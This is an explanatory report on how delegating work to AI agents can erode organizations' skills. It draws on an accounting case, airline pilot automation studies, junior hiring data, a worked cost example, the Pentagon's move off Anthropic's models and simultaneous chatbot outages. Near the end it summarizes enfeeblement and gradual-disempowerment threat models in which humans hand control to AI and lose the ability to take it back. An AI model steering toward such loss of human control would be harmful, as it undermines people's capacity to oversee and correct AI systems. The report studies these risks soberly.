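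For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Its staff use the company's coding agent heavily. Some feared that their technical skills would fade as they wrote less code themselves. Some also said that they now asked the AI questions they would once have asked a colleague, and that junior staff came to senior engineers less often. These accounts are the nearest thing to evidence for the loss of relationships that Microsoft predicted, but they are self-reports from employees of one AI company, and nobody tested their skills.

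Self-reports are a poor guide to skill loss. A worker who does good work with AI has no obvious way to notice that she could no longer do it alone. AccComp's accountants submitted correct reports for years and would probably have described themselves as competent.

None of these studies measures what a whole organization can still do without agents, and testing its members individually could miss lost knowledge. Every accountant in a department might pass a bookkeeping exam even though nobody knows which of the firm's 40 bank accounts the agent reconciles each night. To measure organizational knowledge loss, researchers would have to compare how well similar organizations do their work without agents, before and after delegating it.

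Existing data leave a large gap in what is known about even individuals' skills. Fan (2026) points out in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that AI companies' usage records show what people do with AI but not whether they become better at doing it alone. Experiments measure this more directly, but only in narrow groups and settings. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of their ability, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. This would show much more about how individuals learn over time, but it would still not measure the skills of firms.

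### Fewer junior workers

An organization can also lose expertise by hiring fewer junior staff, and testing its current staff would not show this loss. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, calls this the "skill pipeline problem". Junior developers have traditionally learned by fixing bugs and writing routine features, which AI can now do. If firms hire fewer juniors, and those they hire learn less, the firms will eventually have fewer senior developers who can check the AI's work.

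The evidence that AI is reducing junior hiring is mixed. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites payroll data from Stanford's 2026 AI Index showing that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers in the same firms has grown by 6–12%. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) reports that in France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but total employment there has not discernibly fallen. Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and that youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

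The length of a hiring cut matters more to a firm's future expertise than its cause. A company that takes on no trainees for five years will have no staff with five years' experience whom it trained itself, whether it stopped hiring because of AI or because business was slow.

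## Can an organization keep the ability to work without its agents?

Keeping a skill that an agent has taken over costs money, and the organization may never need that skill again. Few companies regret that their clerks can no longer add long columns of figures in their heads. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers who studied AccComp, admits in an interview that he struggles with this objection (Athow, 2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI…*). He answers that people get insights by working through tedious details, so accountants who stop handling invoices may have less to tell managers about them. He also finds it hard to say which skills a company can safely let go, because one that looks redundant now may matter again when circumstances change.

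### What a retained skill is worth

A worked example, with invented figures, shows what the decision depends on. Suppose a company has a 5% chance each year of losing the system that keeps its books. Recovery takes 60 working days if the staff have lost the skill and 10 if they have kept it, and each day costs €20,000. Retained skill saves 50 days, so on average it is worth

0.05 × 50 × €20,000 = €50,000 a year.

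Keeping the staff in practice at €30,000 a year is worth the money only if the chance of losing the system is above 3%. At 2.5%, the retained skill is worth €25,000, so the practice loses money. Few managers could say with confidence whether the chance in their own organization is above or below 3%.

The calculation leaves out the errors that skilled staff would catch while the system is running. In the 2.5% case, practice would still be worth its cost if it helped them catch mistakes worth more than €5,000 a year. The calculation also uses an average, which is a poor guide for a company that couldn't survive 60 days without accounts. Such a company might sensibly pay more than €50,000, for the same reason that people buy fire insurance.

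### Practising without the system

The example assumes that practice works. Aviation is the best place to check this, because autopilots do most of the flying on ordinary flights and pilots have to take over when something fails. Casner and three colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot which way to steer) switched off. The pilots could still fly by hand, and on the approach to the airport none of them strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

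The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. Without the navigation computer, they made more serious mistakes in tracking the aircraft's position and deciding what to do next. They also struggled to recognize faulty instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the warnings. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks, which suggests that paying close attention to an automated system preserves some skill.

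Bookkeeping is nearly all thinking, so an accounting firm can take little reassurance from the finding that pilots kept their manual skills. Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept their hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and their ability to spot abnormal situations declined significantly. If office skills fade at a similar rate, a yearly exercise would not be frequent enough.

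Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. *Flying the Needles*, a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, found that long-haul pilots flew less accurately by hand than short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often. Recent practice predicted performance better than time since flight school. Ebbatson reached a similar conclusion in a thesis on pilots of highly automated aircraft. Neither study randomly assigned pilots to practise more or less, so other differences between the pilots may explain some of the gap.

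Pilots can also overestimate their own skill. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate on all five. To find out whether its staff can work without agents, an organization should therefore test them.

Regulators encourage manual flying but mostly don't require it. The US regulator's circular *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022) and the European regulator's bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (EASA, 2025) contain only recommendations. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of just over 20 airlines. Most respondents favoured manual flying on ordinary flights, but some commented that many airlines discourage or prohibit it. Pilots avoid it because monitoring software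 records every deviation and they don't want to look careless. Less experienced pilots practise the least. Simulators help, but they are forgiving and lack real weather, traffic and fatigue.

An accounting firm would probably have the same problem getting its staff to practice working without agents. An accountant who closes a client's books by hand will take longer than the agent and may make a mistake the agent would have avoided. If her manager judges her on speed and errors, she will leave the work to the agent, even if the firm's policy is that she should practice.

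### Giving some work back to people

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind suggest in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a system that divides tasks between agents and people should occasionally give people work an agent could have done more efficiently, to prevent the loss of practice that Bainbridge described. The researchers also suggest asking experts to explain their judgments or to write down in advance how a decision might go wrong.

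In bookkeeping, a team might close one client's accounts by hand each month and compare the result with the agent's, which would also test the agent. The accountants would need to do every step, including those the agent normally does unseen, because AccComp lost a step that nobody knew existed.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a system for junior staff that tracks what each person can do and assigns tasks slightly beyond it. An agent would first provide templates and do part of the work, then withdraw this help as the trainee improved. They haven't tested the system. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from the tutor-like chatbot and the coding trial, where people who did more of the thinking themselves tended to learn more.

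Tomašev and colleagues also consider the loss of relationships that Microsoft warned about, since employees may have less to do with one another if agents pass most of the work between them. They suggest sometimes assigning tasks to groups, or having a qualified person pass them on. A company could likewise send a person to some meetings with auditors and suppliers, even when an agent could attend.

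In their interview with Athow, Penttinen and his colleague Joona Ruissalo similarly recommend workshops on difficult cases, training without automation, and regular audits in which employees have to justify the system's outputs. Such audits are inexpensive and could reveal when an accountant can justify a figure only by saying that it came from the agent. They also recommend explanation features, but AccComp's accountants had one and rarely used it, so measures that employees are required to take part in seem more promising than optional ones.

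### Manuals, second suppliers and exit plans

Written procedures are the cheapest remedy, and agents can draft them. A good manual can list which forms to file and in what order, but it can't capture all the tacit knowledge an accountant uses to notice that a client's figures look odd. It may also be out of date. A firm can find some of the gaps by having an employee who doesn't normally do the work complete it from the manual while the agent is off. AccComp's accountants found their manual useful once they had to read it, so a manual probably shortens recovery even if it can't replace practice.

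A second supplier protects against the failure of the first. The US Defense Department recently had to switch suppliers. In early 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's AI, the department ordered its staff and contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defense leaders' shock at realizing how much they relied on Anthropic.

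*Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report in Air Force Times, draws on interviews with people affected by the order to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model. One official said that staff were now using Excel for some of the data searches Claude had done. Developers faced losing agents they had built to sift large amounts of data, and some people delayed the change in the hope that the dispute would end. The head of a software company that supplies the government said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. A source told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that swapping the model was simple but rebuilding what surrounded it was hard.

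The department moved faster than that estimate but missed its own deadline. In September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called relying on a single model a mistake and said that users of one major system liked the replacements better, though he had an interest in saying so. By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

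This was mainly a test of vendor lock-in. Anthropic had announced its large defense contract only in July 2025, so staff had little time to forget how to search data themselves. A former Pentagon official also told Scientific American that the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. The return to Excel shows that some people could still do the work by hand after a short period of reliance, but it doesn't show what would happen after seven years, as at AccComp. In both cases the customer ended the arrangement, so a company that considers only the supplier's finances will underestimate its yearly chance of losing a system.

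Suppliers can also fail together. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were disrupted at the same time, Claude for about three hours. Cornelißen (2026), in *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*, points out that people working with a coding agent could not switch to either of the other obvious choices. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether this was a coincidence or had a shared cause. Tomašev and colleagues warn that dependence on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure, so two agents from different vendors may offer less protection than they appear to. Most companies can wait out a three-hour outage, though, and an accountant who needs ten days to resume work by hand could not help in that time.

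A second supplier weakens the financial case for practice. If it cuts the chance of losing the system completely from 5% to 1% in the invented example, retained skill is worth only €10,000 a year as a means of recovery. But a second supplier does not improve the staff's ability to check what either agent produces, so a company with two suppliers has to justify practice mainly by the errors its staff would catch.

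The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. They must identify alternatives, plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house, and test the plans sufficiently. A bank that hands such a function to an outside company's agents would probably fall under these rules. A plan to bring the work in-house is of little use if nobody there can do it, so a serious test would require employees to do a sample of the work without the agents. The Act wasn't written with employees' skills in mind, and a firm might satisfy it by naming a second supplier.

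Exit plans also need to cover what happens after the agents are gone. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that switching off a system doesn't restore the skills it displaced, and that routines designed around it may continue. The paper also proposes a checklist for shutting down AI systems. Its argument about lost skills rests on earlier research, including the AccComp case, so it adds little new evidence that such losses are common. Budgeting for relearning is still sensible.

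### If every firm delegates the same work

AccComp could hire consultants because other people still understood fixed assets. The enfeeblement argument concerns a world where no such experts remain. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that civilization survives because each generation teaches the next how to run it. If machines could run it instead, people would lose the practical reason to spend years learning, and a society that had stopped teaching would find it hard to start again.

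*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022), describes how competition could lead organizations to lose the ability to work without AI. In their scenario, organizations hand over control to AI systems to keep up with rivals. Displaced workers then find it hard to return to their industries, and people have little incentive to gain knowledge or skills. Humanity could eventually lose the ability to govern itself.

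*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments and economies have served people partly because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. As AI replaces human participation, that need weakens, and so does people's influence. Changes in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another until people could no longer recover that influence. If this is right, keeping accountants in practice would not be enough, because people could stay skilled and still lose their bargaining power.

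The worked example shows how the loss of outside experts would affect a single firm. Suppose that every company has delegated its bookkeeping and recovery without retained skill now takes 200 days instead of 60. If skilled staff could still recover in 10 days, retained skill would save 190 days and be worth

0.05 × 190 × €20,000 = €190,000 a year

to each firm. The same €30,000 of practice would then be an obvious bargain, even at the lower 2.5% chance.

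This gives firms a reason to keep skills as they become rare, which should slow enfeeblement. But a firm can't easily see how many others have stopped training accountants, and it may go on valuing the skill at €50,000 until it tries to hire an accountant. Rivals can also recruit the people it trains, so it pays the full cost of training and gets only part of the benefit. Each firm could therefore reasonably cut back on training, and together they could leave too few experts for an emergency.

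Societies have lost many skills without much harm. Few office workers can use a slide rule or repair a typewriter, for example. But in most such cases, somebody still understands the replacement. Engineers know how a calculator works and can check its answers. Losing a skill would enfeeble people only if they also lost the ability to check, repair or replace the machines that took it over.

Competition may also reward firms that keep expertise. A consultancy that still had good accountants could charge a great deal when other firms' systems failed, much as AccComp's former supplier sold it help. But customers often can't tell which firms have kept their expertise until something goes wrong. Two accounting firms may produce identical reports for years even though only one could do so without its agents, and the other can charge less in the meantime because it doesn't pay for its staff to practice.

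AI can also teach people and document work. A company that has lost one supplier could use another's model to train its staff, perhaps much faster than AccComp's workshops did. This makes a 200-day recovery less likely when only one supplier fails. Such training helps much less if the company has lost access to AI altogether, or if it needs people who can judge whether the AI teacher is right.

There is little evidence that delegating work to AI has caused whole professions or societies to lose skills. AccComp shows that one unit of a firm can lose a skill, though to ordinary software rather than AI. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* argues that managers mistake AI output for real capability and hire fewer people, so firms lose know-how and their combined losses make the economy more fragile. It is a conceptual paper with no new data, and it extends its argument from software development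 to other professions by analogy. Nobody has measured whether many firms are losing the same skill at once. The mixed figures on junior hiring don't show that any profession is running out of people to train its successors, and there is no recorded case of a society being unable to take back essential work it had delegated to AI.
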